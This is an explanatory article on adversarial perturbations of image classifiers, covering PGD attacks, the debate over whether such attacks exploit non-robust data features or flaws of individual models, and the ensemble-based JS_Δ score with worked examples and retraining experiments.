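# Using ensembles of models to test whether adversarial perturbations exploit non-robust features

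## Adversarial perturbations and non-robust features

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it while a person still sees the original class. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. For example, a classifier may label a photograph of a dog as a plane with high confidence after a change that is often too faint for a person to notice. Researchers have disagreed for more than a decade about why this works. One possible explanation is that the perturbation alters patterns that people do not see but that really do go with planes in the training data. Another is that it exploits a defect in the attacked network that a second network trained on the same data would lack. An ensemble, meaning several models trained separately for the same task, can help distinguish these explanations by showing whether the perturbation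 also affects the other models. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) turned that check into a numerical score in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*.

### How an attack works

A classifier takes an input x and returns one number per class. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, x consists of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. The network's last step, softmax, converts its raw class scores into positive numbers that sum to 1 and serve as probabilities, such as 0.93 for "dog" and 0.04 for "cat". The class with the largest probability is the prediction. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss L, usually the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label. This loss is 0.07 for a probability of 0.93 and 3.2 for a probability of 0.04.

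An attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the input. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried. For AlexNet, a photograph classifier, the average distortion was about 0.0065, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 1.

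Later work mostly fixes the size of the change in advance. The perturbation budget ε is then the most that any pixel value may change, commonly 8/255, or about 3% of the range. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that digital images often store 8 bits per pixel, which makes 1/255 the finest difference they can record. Some papers instead limit the overall length of the change (its ℓ2 norm), so an ε of 0.5 in one paper can be a subtler attack than it looks beside an ε of 8/255 in another.

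The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the benchmark for testing defences. In a targeted attack the attacker picks a wrong class t and repeats one update:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_k - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k, t))\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether a small increase in each of the 3,072 numbers would raise or lower the loss for class t. The sign function keeps only that direction, and each number then moves by a step α so as to lower the loss, which makes t more probable. Π_ε then limits each value to within ε of the original image. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, used ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and ten steps, and made a CIFAR-10 classifier predict the chosen class on 99.6% of images. An untargeted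 attack has no t, so it raises the loss on the true label, with a plus sign in the formula, and any wrong prediction counts as a success.

PGD could get stuck at a poor solution. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. This suggests that gradient-based methods will seldom find a perturbation with much higher loss, though rare ones may exist.

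Goodfellow and colleagues explain that such small changes matter because their effects add up across many inputs. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m. Moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by εmn. With 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255, the shift is about 96 times the average weight magnitude. The effects of random changes of the same size would mostly cancel.

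### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The first explanation uses terms from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They consider a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. For example, a feature could score how furry an image looks. For convenience, they shift and scale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data.

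A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it correlates with the true label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over the data distribution 𝒟, which means over all the inputs the task could produce and not only over the training set. A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if the correlation survives the worst perturbation the budget allows:

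$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

The set Δ(x) contains every allowed change to x, and the infimum is taken separately for each input, so it corresponds to the most harmful change to that input. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0, which means an attacker can push its average correlation with the label below zero. Crawford and colleagues call anything that correlates with the label across the distribution a data feature, to distinguish it from the quirks of a single network. Nakkiran, among others, thinks the definition of non-robust features is too permissive to be informative.

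*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the definitions with an artificial task. Each case has one strong input and many weak ones, say 900. The strong input equals the label y in 95% of cases and −y in the rest. Each weak input equals 0.1y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign matches y only 54% of the time. But averaging all 900 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1/30, and the sign of the average matches y in 99.9% of cases.

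An attacker who can move every input by up to ε = 0.2 can lower the strong input's correlation with the label from 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 to 0.70. The average of the weak inputs, scaled to variance 1, starts with a slightly higher correlation of 0.95. But the attacker can shift all 900 weak inputs against the label at once, which moves their average from 0.1y to −0.1y and the correlation to −0.95. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) gives a formula for both calculations. For a feature that is a weighted sum of inputs, the worst-case correlation is the clean correlation minus ε times a constant that measures the feature's sensitivity.

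| Feature | Clean correlation | Sensitivity | Worst case at ε = 0.2 | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong input | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.70 | 95% | 95% |
| Average of 900 weak inputs | 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.95 − 0.2 × 9.5 = −0.95 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Checking any single weak input would not reveal the attack, because the shift is only a fifth of the ordinary noise. A classifier trained only for accuracy will rely on the weak inputs because together they predict better. Tsipras and colleagues proved that this vulnerability is unavoidable in their task. With these numbers, any classifier that reaches 99% accuracy on clean inputs has at most 19% accuracy under attack, no matter how good its learning algorithm is or how much data it was trained on.

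Adversarial training makes a model resist perturbations by training it on perturbed inputs, but the model loses some accuracy on clean ones. Here, the resulting classifier relies on the strong input and scores 95% with or without an attack. Real image models also lose clean accuracy, but they gain less robustness. The robust CIFAR-10 models compared in *VanillaBench* (2026) reach 82–94% on clean images and 27–64% under attack at 8/255, and their clean accuracy is lower than that of ordinary models, even when the architecture is the same.

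It is harder to establish empirically whether photographs contain anything like the 900 weak inputs. Goh examined simple linear features for telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10 and found no single feature that was both useful and fragile. But Goh could build one by adding up many fragile features that were each of little use, as in the artificial task.

### Features of the data or flaws of one model

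Ilyas and colleagues argue that ordinary image classifiers, like the classifier that relies on the weak inputs, depend on fragile patterns. Training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it, and an attack reverses the fragile ones. Their main evidence was that networks trained only on perturbed, seemingly mislabelled images still classified normal images far better than chance.

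On the rival explanation, the perturbation is unrelated to what distinguishes the classes. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, sketch the simplest case, in which a classifier puts a large weight on a direction that carries no information about natural images. For example, suppose we add to the artificial task 1,000 inputs that are always zero, like the black border around a scanned digit. Plain gradient descent never changes the weights on these inputs, because the gradient for a weight is proportional to its input, so the weights keep their random initial values. Suppose each is +0.05 or −0.05. The classifier still performs well on real data, but an attacker who knows the weights can move each of these inputs by 0.2 in the direction of its weight's sign and shift the score by 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 10, which may be enough to change the answer. Crawford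 and colleagues call an adversarial example an adversarial bug if it exploits a flaw of a single trained model without changing data features.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) argues that adversarial vulnerability can arise from useful features, and that with standard attacks it does. Many readers took the title to mean that adversarial examples are never bugs, but in reply to critics, Engstrom and colleagues listed "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the claims they did not intend to make. A footnote in the revised paper, which cites Nakkiran's response, allows for other causes. Engstrom and colleagues also rejected the idea that the dataset is solely responsible, since some architectures may never learn a predictive pattern that is present in the data.

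Nakkiran showed that bugs can be produced deliberately. The method changes the PGD update so that it pushes one network towards the wrong class while keeping ten others, trained from different random starting weights, on the right one. The resulting perturbations fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time and a freshly trained network 0.8% of the time. With the same budget, ordinary PGD fooled the attacked network 99.6% of the time and the new one 52.1% of the time. So a network can have bugs and also rely on non-robust features, and the remaining question is which of the two a given perturbation exploits. It may exploit both, as Crawford and colleagues expect the two kinds to lie on a continuum. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) see no consensus on the mechanism and propose another explanation, that attacks exploit interference between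 features that a network has packed into too few dimensions.

The distinction matters because better training might remove the flaws of individual models but would leave predictive, brittle patterns in the data for the next model to learn.

### What separately trained models share

A perturbation transfers when it was made for one model and also causes errors in another. Szegedy and colleagues noticed this from the start. They altered handwritten digits until one of two small networks got every digit wrong, then gave the same digits to the other network. It misclassified 20.3% or 6.6% of them, depending on which network the digits had been altered for, whereas larger random noise caused no errors in either network. The rates are modest, but the researchers had searched for the smallest change that would cause an error in the first network, so that change was less likely to be large enough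 to cause one in the second. Networks trained on entirely different examples also misclassified some of the altered digits.

The features explanation accounts for this directly. Any classifier trained on the artificial task, from any random start and on any large sample, gives the 900 weak inputs positive weights, so a perturbation that pushes them all against the label damages every such classifier. On the dead inputs, a second model has its own random weights, half of them with the opposite sign. The contributions therefore mostly cancel, and the perturbation that shifted the first model's score by 10 typically shifts the second model's by about 0.3. Averaging the outputs of several models preserves the effect of perturbing the weak inputs but nearly eliminates the effect of perturbing the dead ones. An ensemble should therefore separate the two explanations, because models trained separately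 on the same task should share what they learned from the data and differ in what came from chance.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried a version of this test in 2014 to find out whether adversarial examples come from quirks of individual networks that averaging would remove. They trained twelve networks on handwritten digits, each from a different random seed, and attacked them with a single gradient step. The ensemble's error rate was 91.1% on perturbations designed against all twelve networks and 87.9% on perturbations designed against just one, so the other eleven must have responded to those too. This is strong evidence against quirks as the main cause, at least for this attack. However, the perturbation budget was 0.25, about eight times 8/255, and a change that large can alter shared patterns even if it also exploits quirks. A smaller budget could give a different mixture of the two.

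Inferring from the models' agreement that a perturbation exploits features also assumes that the models don't share the same flaws. Networks with the same architecture and training procedure may share some, and a perturbation that exploited a shared flaw would change the whole ensemble's predictions without altering any feature of the data. The test can also miss a real feature, because if only the attacked model had learned a predictive pattern, reversing that pattern would hardly affect the others.

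## How the ensemble score is computed

The ensemble score, which Crawford and colleagues write as JS_Δ, measures how much a perturbation changes the average prediction of models not used in the attack. The score is this change as a fraction of the usual difference in average prediction between clean images of the two classes involved. Suppose a perturbation makes one model classify a cat as a dog. A score near 1 means the other models' average prediction changed about as much as if a clean photograph of a dog had replaced the cat, while a score near 0 means it hardly changed.

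### The procedure

To compute the score for one perturbed image:

1. Train a model f₀ and attack it. Crawford and colleagues use targeted PGD with 100 steps of size ε/10, and they keep a perturbed image only if it changes f₀'s prediction.
2. Train N more models on the same data, with the same architecture and optimisation procedure but from new random seeds. Crawford and colleagues train four.
3. Give each new model the source image and the perturbed image, and average the models' outputs for each.
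4. Compute the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the two averages.
5. Divide by the average Jensen–Shannon distance between the ensemble's outputs on clean images of the two classes.

In symbols:

$$\tilde f(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(x),\qquad JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{src})\,\|\,\tilde f(x_{adv})\big)}{\rho_{y_{src},\,y_{adv}}}$$

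The normaliser ρ in the denominator is the expected value of JS(f̃(x₁) ‖ f̃(x₂)), where x₁ is a random clean image with the source label and x₂ is a random clean image with the adversarial label. This ρ is unrelated to the ρ in "ρ-useful feature".

The averaged output f̃ is a rough estimate, from four models, of the expected output over all the models this training procedure could produce from different seeds. Since the Jensen–Shannon distance compares probability distributions, the outputs to average are the softmax probabilities, not the raw class scores.

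Because all the models in an ensemble are trained with the "same optimisation procedure", when Crawford and colleagues attack an adversarially trained model, they also train the other four adversarially. Each training method therefore has its own ensemble and its own normaliser. If a robust model's perturbations score higher than an ordinary model's, part of the gap may come from differences in how the two ensembles respond.

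### The distance, with a worked example

Let p be the ensemble's output on the source image, q its output on the perturbed image and m the midpoint (p + q)/2. The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages two terms, which measure how much p and q each differ from the midpoint:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=\tfrac12 D(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D(q\,\|\,m),\qquad D(p\,\|\,m)=\sum_k p_k\log_2\frac{p_k}{m_k}$$

The sum runs over the classes. The divergence is 0 when p and q are identical. With base-2 logarithms, it reaches its maximum of 1 when no class has a nonzero probability under both p and q. Swapping p and q doesn't change the divergence. The Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of the divergence, as defined in SciPy, a standard Python library for scientific computing.

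Crawford and colleagues call their quantity a distance but give no formula, and they write it with a double bar, a common notation for divergences. At least one software package has returned the divergence under the name of the distance, so someone recomputing the score could easily get a different quantity from the one the paper used.

In an example task with three classes (cat, dog and ship), the ensemble outputs (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) on a clean image of a cat. Perturbations A and B each make the attacked model classify this image as a dog. The ensemble outputs (0.88, 0.07, 0.05) after perturbation A and (0.20, 0.75, 0.05) after perturbation B. On a clean image of a dog, it outputs (0.05, 0.90, 0.05). For simplicity, the normaliser is computed from these two clean images alone.

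For perturbation B, the midpoint is (0.55, 0.40, 0.05). The source's term is 0.90 log₂(0.90/0.55) + 0.05 log₂(0.05/0.40) = 0.639 − 0.150 = 0.489, and ship contributes nothing because its probability is unchanged. The perturbed image's term is 0.20 log₂(0.20/0.55) + 0.75 log₂(0.75/0.40) = −0.292 + 0.680 = 0.388. The divergence is the average of the two terms, 0.439. The same calculation for the clean cat and the clean dog gives 0.667, so B's score is 0.439/0.667 = 0.66 using divergences, or 0.662/0.817 = 0.81 using distances.

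| Image | Ensemble output (cat, dog, ship) | Divergence from source | Distance from source | Score from divergences | Score from distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation A | (0.88, 0.07, 0.05) | 0.0013 | 0.036 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| Perturbation B | (0.20, 0.75, 0.05) | 0.439 | 0.662 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Clean dog | (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | 0.667 | 0.817 | 1 | 1 |

Crawford and colleagues report the percentage of perturbed images that score below cut-offs of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. Perturbation A scores below all three if the score uses divergences, but above 0.01 and only just below 0.05 if it uses distances. The cut-offs are much stricter with distances. With divergences, the ensemble's probability for "dog" can double from 0.05 to 0.10, while "cat" falls by the same amount, and the score is still just under 0.01. With distances, the 0.01 cut-off allows a rise of only about 0.004.

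If the normaliser is a single clean pair, the distance score is exactly the square root of the divergence score, so a cut-off of 0.01 for divergences is the same test as 0.10 for distances. If the normaliser is an average over many pairs, the relation is only approximate, because an average of square roots is smaller than the square root of the average. The base of the logarithm doesn't matter, since it cancels in the division. The paper's wording fits the distance better, but a replication should report which version it used.

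### What the normaliser corrects

Without the division, the score would depend on how confident the models are. A more cautious ensemble might output (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) on a typical cat and (0.20, 0.60, 0.20) on a typical dog. A perturbation that fully changed its cat output into its dog output would produce a divergence of only 0.15, compared with 0.67 for the confident ensemble above. After the division, both perturbations score 1. Crawford and colleagues say they normalise because more confident models produce larger distances between classes, so the raw divergences would reflect both the models' confidence and the effect of the perturbation.

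The normaliser also depends on the pair of classes. If an ensemble often confuses cats with dogs, its outputs on clean images of cats and dogs will be closer together than those for cats and ships. The same shift in the ensemble's output therefore gets a higher score when the attack turns a cat into a "dog" than when it turns a cat into a "ship".

A score can exceed 1 because the normaliser averages over all clean pairs, including photographs that are difficult for the ensemble, and a strong perturbation can push the output further than a typical clean image would. If the ensemble gave (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) on a perturbed version of the cat above, the score would be 1.19 using divergences or 1.09 using distances.

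The formula has no matching reference point at the lower end. A score of 0 means the ensemble's output didn't change at all, but even random noise of the same size would change it a little. How far above 0 a score must be to be meaningful depends on the size of that change, which varies with the budget and the models. Measuring the ensemble's response to random noise within the same budget would provide a baseline. Crawford and colleagues don't say how they chose their three cut-offs, so the percentages below them are best read as points on a distribution.

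### From a change in output to a change in features

The steps so far measure a change in the models' outputs. To relate that change to data features, Crawford and colleagues assume that the perturbation has significantly manipulated data features if the ensemble's outputs on the source and perturbed images diverge significantly, and that the attacker relied largely on other weaknesses if the outputs agree. They base this on earlier findings that networks of many kinds reach very similar decision boundaries from different random seeds, which suggests that the networks use the same predictive patterns. They expect the assumption to fail for some architectures and datasets, particularly where performance varies a lot between training runs.

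The first half would be wrong if the models shared a flaw, and the second half would be wrong if only the attacked model had learned the pattern. The formula also has the weakness that it does not account for which class the ensemble moved towards. Suppose a third perturbation, also designed to produce "dog", leaves the ensemble at (0.20, 0.05, 0.75), a confident "ship". Its divergence from the source is the same as B's, so it gets the same score, 0.66 or 0.81. Yet B made the ensemble respond as it does to dogs, while the third perturbation had some other effect. A perturbation that merely made the ensemble unsure, at (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), would score 0.39 or 0.63 even though "cat" remained the most probable class.

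Work on transfer usually separates targeted from non-targeted transfer. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) count a transfer as targeted if the second model makes the same error as the first, and as non-targeted if the second model's prediction changes to any other class. The ensemble score is closer to the non-targeted kind, but it is graded. Transfer in their sense is all or nothing for each model, because it depends on whether the source and perturbed images lie on different sides of that model's decision boundary. The score also reflects movement that doesn't cross the boundary. This makes the score more sensitive than a transfer rate, but a middling value is harder to interpret. Reporting the ensemble's probability for the target class next to the score would remove much of the ambiguity.

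The first half of the assumption seems safest when the ensemble's prediction shifts strongly towards the attacker's target, because an arbitrary flaw would have to push several separately trained models towards the same wrong class.

### Why the attacked model stays out of the average

Every successful perturbation changes the attacked model's output, so including that model in the average would raise the score of every successful perturbation. The distortion would be worst for bugs, which the score is meant to detect.

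A perfect bug moves the attacked model from the cat output to the clean-dog output and leaves every other model unchanged, so its score should be 0. If the attacked model were added to the other four as a fifth member, the average would move from (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.73, 0.22, 0.05), and the bug would score 0.07 from divergences or 0.27 from distances. If the attacked model replaced one of the four, the average would move to about (0.69, 0.26, 0.05), and the score would be 0.10 or 0.32. All four scores are above the 0.05 cut-off, so a flaw in one model would look like partial use of data features.

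The ensemble excludes the attacked model. In the description of their experiments, Crawford and colleagues say that they estimate f̃ with four models from different random seeds for each attacked model. Taken literally, the paper's formula would include the attacked model in the sum, because it numbers the ensemble's members from 0, which is also the attacked model's index.

The score would again be 0.10 or 0.32 if one of the four legitimate members were completely fooled and the other three did not respond, or if all four moved a quarter of the way. The score could not then distinguish a flaw that two models happen to share from a pattern that every model learned weakly. Comparing the four members' outputs would separate the two cases and require no extra computation.

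### What the score responds to in a linear model

The score does not measure the proportion of a perturbation that consists of data features. A small linear model, which is not from Crawford and colleagues' paper, illustrates why.

Suppose there are two classes, and each model i computes a linear score gᵢ(x) that is positive when it predicts the source class. The gradient of gᵢ, the direction in which the score rises fastest, is wᵢ = u + vᵢ. The part u corresponds to what the models learned from the data. It is the same in every model and has length 1. The part vᵢ is specific to model i, like the random weights on dead inputs, and has length 2. The vectors u and vᵢ are all at right angles to one another, so each gradient has length √(1² + 2²) = √5. Every model has the same margin on the source image, gᵢ = c.

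The attacker knows only model 0 and moves the image a distance ε directly against w₀. The attacked model's score falls by ε√5, and it reaches zero, the decision boundary, when ε = c/√5. For any other model the fall is

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{w_0\cdot w_i}{\lVert w_0\rVert}=\varepsilon\,\frac{u\cdot u}{\sqrt5}=\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt5},$$

because only the shared parts overlap. The other models therefore reach their boundaries at ε = c√5, which is five times the budget. The same is true of the ensemble, however many members it has, since none of their private parts overlaps with the attack.

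To compute ensemble scores from this, let c = 3 and convert each gᵢ into a probability with the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−g)), the two-class version of softmax. A clean image of the source class then has a probability of 0.95 for that class. For the normaliser, suppose a clean image of the other class has gᵢ = −3, so its probability for the source class is 0.05.

| Budget, as a multiple of what the attacked model's boundary requires | Attacked model's probability for the source class | Ensemble's probability for the source class | Score from divergences | Score from distances |
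|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 5 | below 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 10 | below 0.001 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |

The perturbation has the same direction in every row, and the shared part always accounts for a fifth of its squared length, with the private part making up the rest. Yet the score rises from almost 0 to 1. At the smallest budget that works, someone applying the cut-offs would probably call the perturbation a bug, and at ten times that budget they would say that it manipulates data features, although it does both at every budget. Scores that rise with the budget therefore don't show on their own that attackers have switched from exploiting flaws to exploiting features, because lengthening the same mixture would also raise the score.

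The score measures how far the ensemble moved, so it depends on the perturbation's direction as well as its length. An attacker who moved only along v₀ would cross the attacked model's boundary at just 1.12 times the minimum budget, and the ensemble would not respond at any budget. Such a perturbation is a pure bug, and Nakkiran's non-transferring attack is designed to do something similar. An attacker who moved only along u would need 2.24 times the minimum budget and would bring every model to its boundary at once, for a score of 0.29 or 0.54. At that same budget, the ordinary attack along the full gradient scores only 0.04 or 0.19.

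The cosine of the angle between two models' gradients isolates direction. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) approximates a model's loss near an image by a straight line. Under this approximation, if the overall length of the perturbation is limited to ε, the strongest attack on a model follows that model's gradient. The loss this attack adds in a second model, divided by the loss a direct attack on the second model would add, equals this cosine. In the example above, the cosine is 1/(√5 × √5) = 1/5, the same factor of five as before, and it does not depend on ε. For other limits on the perturbation, such as the per-pixel limit that Crawford and colleagues use, the formula changes slightly but has the same structure.

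In the same analysis, the length of the second model's gradient has a separate effect. Whatever the direction of the attack, a model with a steeper gradient responds more, and strongly regularised models tend to have shallower gradients. The normaliser does not remove this effect, because it compares clean images that are far apart, which is a poor measure of the slope around any one of them. A training method that halved every gradient around the source image but left the margins and clean predictions unchanged would lower the ensemble score at a given budget without changing which patterns the models rely on.

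### How closely real networks follow the linear model

Dividing a perturbation into a shared and a private part has an empirical precedent. In *Adversarial Example Decomposition*, He, Lou and colleagues (2018) trained ten ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and attacked the first. To estimate the shared part of each perturbation, they made a second perturbation against the average of the other nine networks. They removed the component of the original perturbation in that shared direction and treated the remainder as private. They then tested the original, shared and private perturbations on five more networks that had not been used to make them. The perturbation budget was equivalent to about 4/255.

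| Perturbation | Attacked network's prediction changed | Five unseen networks' predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.3% | 46.7% |
| Shared part | 63.7% | 59.5% |
| Private part | 60.2% | 20.3% |

So ordinary perturbations contain a private component, which works mainly on the network they were made for. This component was also larger than the shared one, with an average length of 1.319 against 0.386, a ratio of 3.4 compared with 2 in the linear model. The separation was imperfect, because a truly private component should hardly have affected the unseen networks, but with a set of five networks, and so four in the average, it still changed 24.6% of their predictions. He and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of averaging out noise in so many dimensions. They trained every network for only ten epochs, which may have left the networks more different from one another than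 full training would.

Two further results from the same paper match the linear model's predictions about budget and direction. At a third of the standard budget, the original perturbations changed 39.0% of the attacked network's predictions and 14.4% of the unseen networks'. At double the standard budget, the figures were 81.2% and 73.6%, so the gap narrowed as the budget grew. He and colleagues also recombined the two parts of the perturbations with twice as much weight on the shared part, then rescaled the result to the full budget. This lowered success against the attacked network by only about one point, to 68.5%, but raised success against the unseen networks from 51.0% to 65.2%. Attacks that work almost equally well on one model can therefore have very different effects on an ensemble.

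He and colleagues also found a component specific to one architecture, DenseNet121. They took the shared perturbation for DenseNet121 and removed what it had in common with attacks on three other architectures. The remainder changed 43.1% of predictions by new DenseNet121 networks but only 26.0% by networks with other designs. A single-architecture ensemble, like those Crawford and colleagues use, would respond to such a component and count it as a data feature. The component might be a data feature that only that architecture learns, but it might equally be a flaw that the architecture produces every time.

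The linear model understates how well attacks transfer. With a private part 3.4 times as long as the shared part, it implies that other networks need almost 13 times the attacked network's budget, which is hard to reconcile with the 46.7% in the table above. One reason may be that He and colleagues underestimated the shared part, since their average over nine networks was still noisy. Another is that real decision boundaries curve. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports that the gradients of different image classifiers were almost at right angles, with cosines close to 0, but that the models' decision boundaries aligned well and non-targeted attacks transferred. The ensemble score is a better measure than the gradient in this respect, because it measures the effect of the full perturbation, whereas a gradient describes only the immediate surroundings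 of an image.

A real attack also doesn't keep to one direction, because PGD recomputes the gradient at every step. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) found that, under a similar iterative attack, the gradients of two models can grow increasingly different after the first few steps. Later steps would then add more to the private part than to the shared one. However, longer attacks did not transfer worse in He and colleagues' experiment. When the number of steps increased from 5 to 100, success against the nine other networks rose from 43.4% to 48.6%, while success against the attacked network rose from 65.2% to 72.9%.

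The assumption of equal margins is the least realistic. Katzir and Elovici trained a network on handwritten digits and 100 more that differed only in their initial weights. For each of 1,000 images, they made 100 perturbations that lay just beyond the first network's boundary and computed the share of the 100 other networks that each one fooled. The standard deviation of this share was 0.02 between perturbations of the same image, compared with 0.18 across all images. Transfer therefore depended much more on the image than on the particular perturbation, presumably because some images lie close to every network's boundary. An ensemble score also reflects the source image as well as the perturbation.

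Crawford and colleagues score only successful perturbations, so the average score depends on which images have margins small enough for the attack to overcome. At a small budget, an attack succeeds mainly on images that were already close to the attacked model's boundary. Some of these are hard for every model, but on others only the attacked model has an unusually small margin. Suppose that in the linear model the attacked model has a margin of 1 on some image while the others keep their margin of 3. The smallest successful perturbation is then a third as long as before, and its score drops from 0.005 to 0.0005, or from 0.07 to 0.02 with distances, although its direction is the same. At larger budgets, attacks also succeed on images with ordinary margins, which have higher scores. This selection could make the average score rise with the budget even if every attack used the same mixture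 of shared and private directions.

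## Evidence from retraining and image transformations

A high ensemble score can come from a flaw the models share as well as from features of the data. Retraining tests more directly what the perturbations contain. Researchers perturb the images in a training set, label each one with the attack's target class, train a new model on these pairs, and test it on unperturbed images with correct labels. If the perturbations contain patterns that do predict their target classes, the new model should recognise those classes in the unperturbed images.

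As Engstrom and colleagues argue, if the perturbations exploit only flaws of the attacked model, a new model trained on the perturbed images should fail on clean test images. For example, if an attack changes only inputs that are always zero in real data, the new model can fit the training labels by relying on those inputs. But they are all zero in the clean test images, so the model can't use them to classify those images.

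### Two mislabelled training sets

Ilyas and colleagues ran this experiment on CIFAR-10. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 and chose a target class for each training image. They then used 100 steps of PGD to perturb each image so that the network assigned it to the target class, keeping the L2 norm of the perturbation within 0.5. They labelled each perturbed image with its target class, so most of the new set looks mislabelled to a person.

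In the training set D_rand, each image has a target drawn at random from the ten classes, so its visible content is unrelated to its label. In D_det, the target is always the next class in the list, so every bird is labelled "cat" and every cat "deer". The visible content of D_det does predict the label, but by a rule that fails on the test set, where cats are labelled "cat". D_det is the stricter test because the new model can do well only if it follows the perturbations despite the conflicting evidence of the robust features.

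| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| D_rand | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| D_det | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet consists of larger photographs of animals in nine classes. Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11% on Restricted ImageNet, and a model that relied on the visible content of D_det would score close to zero. Ilyas and colleagues also found that only 16.2% of the CIFAR-10 D_det model's answers matched the shifted labels (bird as "cat", and so on). The perturbations, which people can hardly see, influenced this model more than the visible objects did. The models also reached 55% (D_rand) and 44% (D_det) on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set, so the results don't depend on one heavily used test set.

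### How much robust features contribute

A weakness of D_rand is that a slight correlation between a robust feature and the new labels can produce high test accuracy. The artificial task with one strong input and 900 weak ones shows how. The strong input equals the true label, +1 or −1, in 95% of cases, and a change of 0.2 cannot reverse its sign. Random new labels are at first unrelated to the strong input, but the attack moves that input by 0.2 towards each new label, so the average product of input and label rises from 0 to 0.2. A linear classifier trained on this input alone would get only half of the training cases right, but it would learn a positive weight, which is enough to classify 95% of clean cases correctly.

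With the fixed rule, the new label is the opposite of the true one. The attack raises the average product only from −0.90 to −0.70, so the classifier learns a negative weight and gets 95% of clean cases wrong. The strong input therefore cannot explain success on D_det.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect on CIFAR-10. Goh trained a new linear classifier on only the ten linear features of a robustly trained classifier, whose robustness can be checked mathematically. The new classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on the clean test set after training on D_rand and 6.8% after training on D_det. The total accuracy for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, but Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which matches the Restricted ImageNet result.

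Goh calls the 23.5% a weak lower bound, because a deep network could extract more from robust features than a linear classifier can. But the figure could also be too high. Goh defined robustness by changes of length 0.25, half the budget of the attacks that produced the training sets, so an attack might have reversed some of these "robust" features. The D_det result suggests that this was rare, because an accuracy below chance means that the features still mostly indicated the original class.

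A control experiment by Ilyas and colleagues gave similar numbers. They rebuilt both training sets by attacking an adversarially trained network, which relies less on non-robust features. New networks trained on these sets reached 25.2% accuracy for D_rand and 5.8% for D_det, and the D_det network's predictions matched the shifted labels 65.5% of the time. So leakage may explain a substantial part of the D_rand result, but there is no sign that it raised accuracy for D_det. Engstrom and colleagues say concern about leakage was a main reason for designing D_det.

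Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) extended the experiment to medicine in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, and the same caution applies. They used five collections of small medical images, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and retinal scans. For each collection, they trained a network and used 100 steps of PGD, with a budget of 4/255, to perturb the training images it classified correctly toward randomly chosen target classes. They then labelled the perturbed images with those classes and trained new networks on them. After an extensive search for good training settings, they found that the new networks scored well above chance on all five clean test sets. Balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, was 59.24% on the tissue slides (PathMNIST), where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on the chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), where guessing gives 50%.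 A budget of 8/255 gave the same overall pattern.

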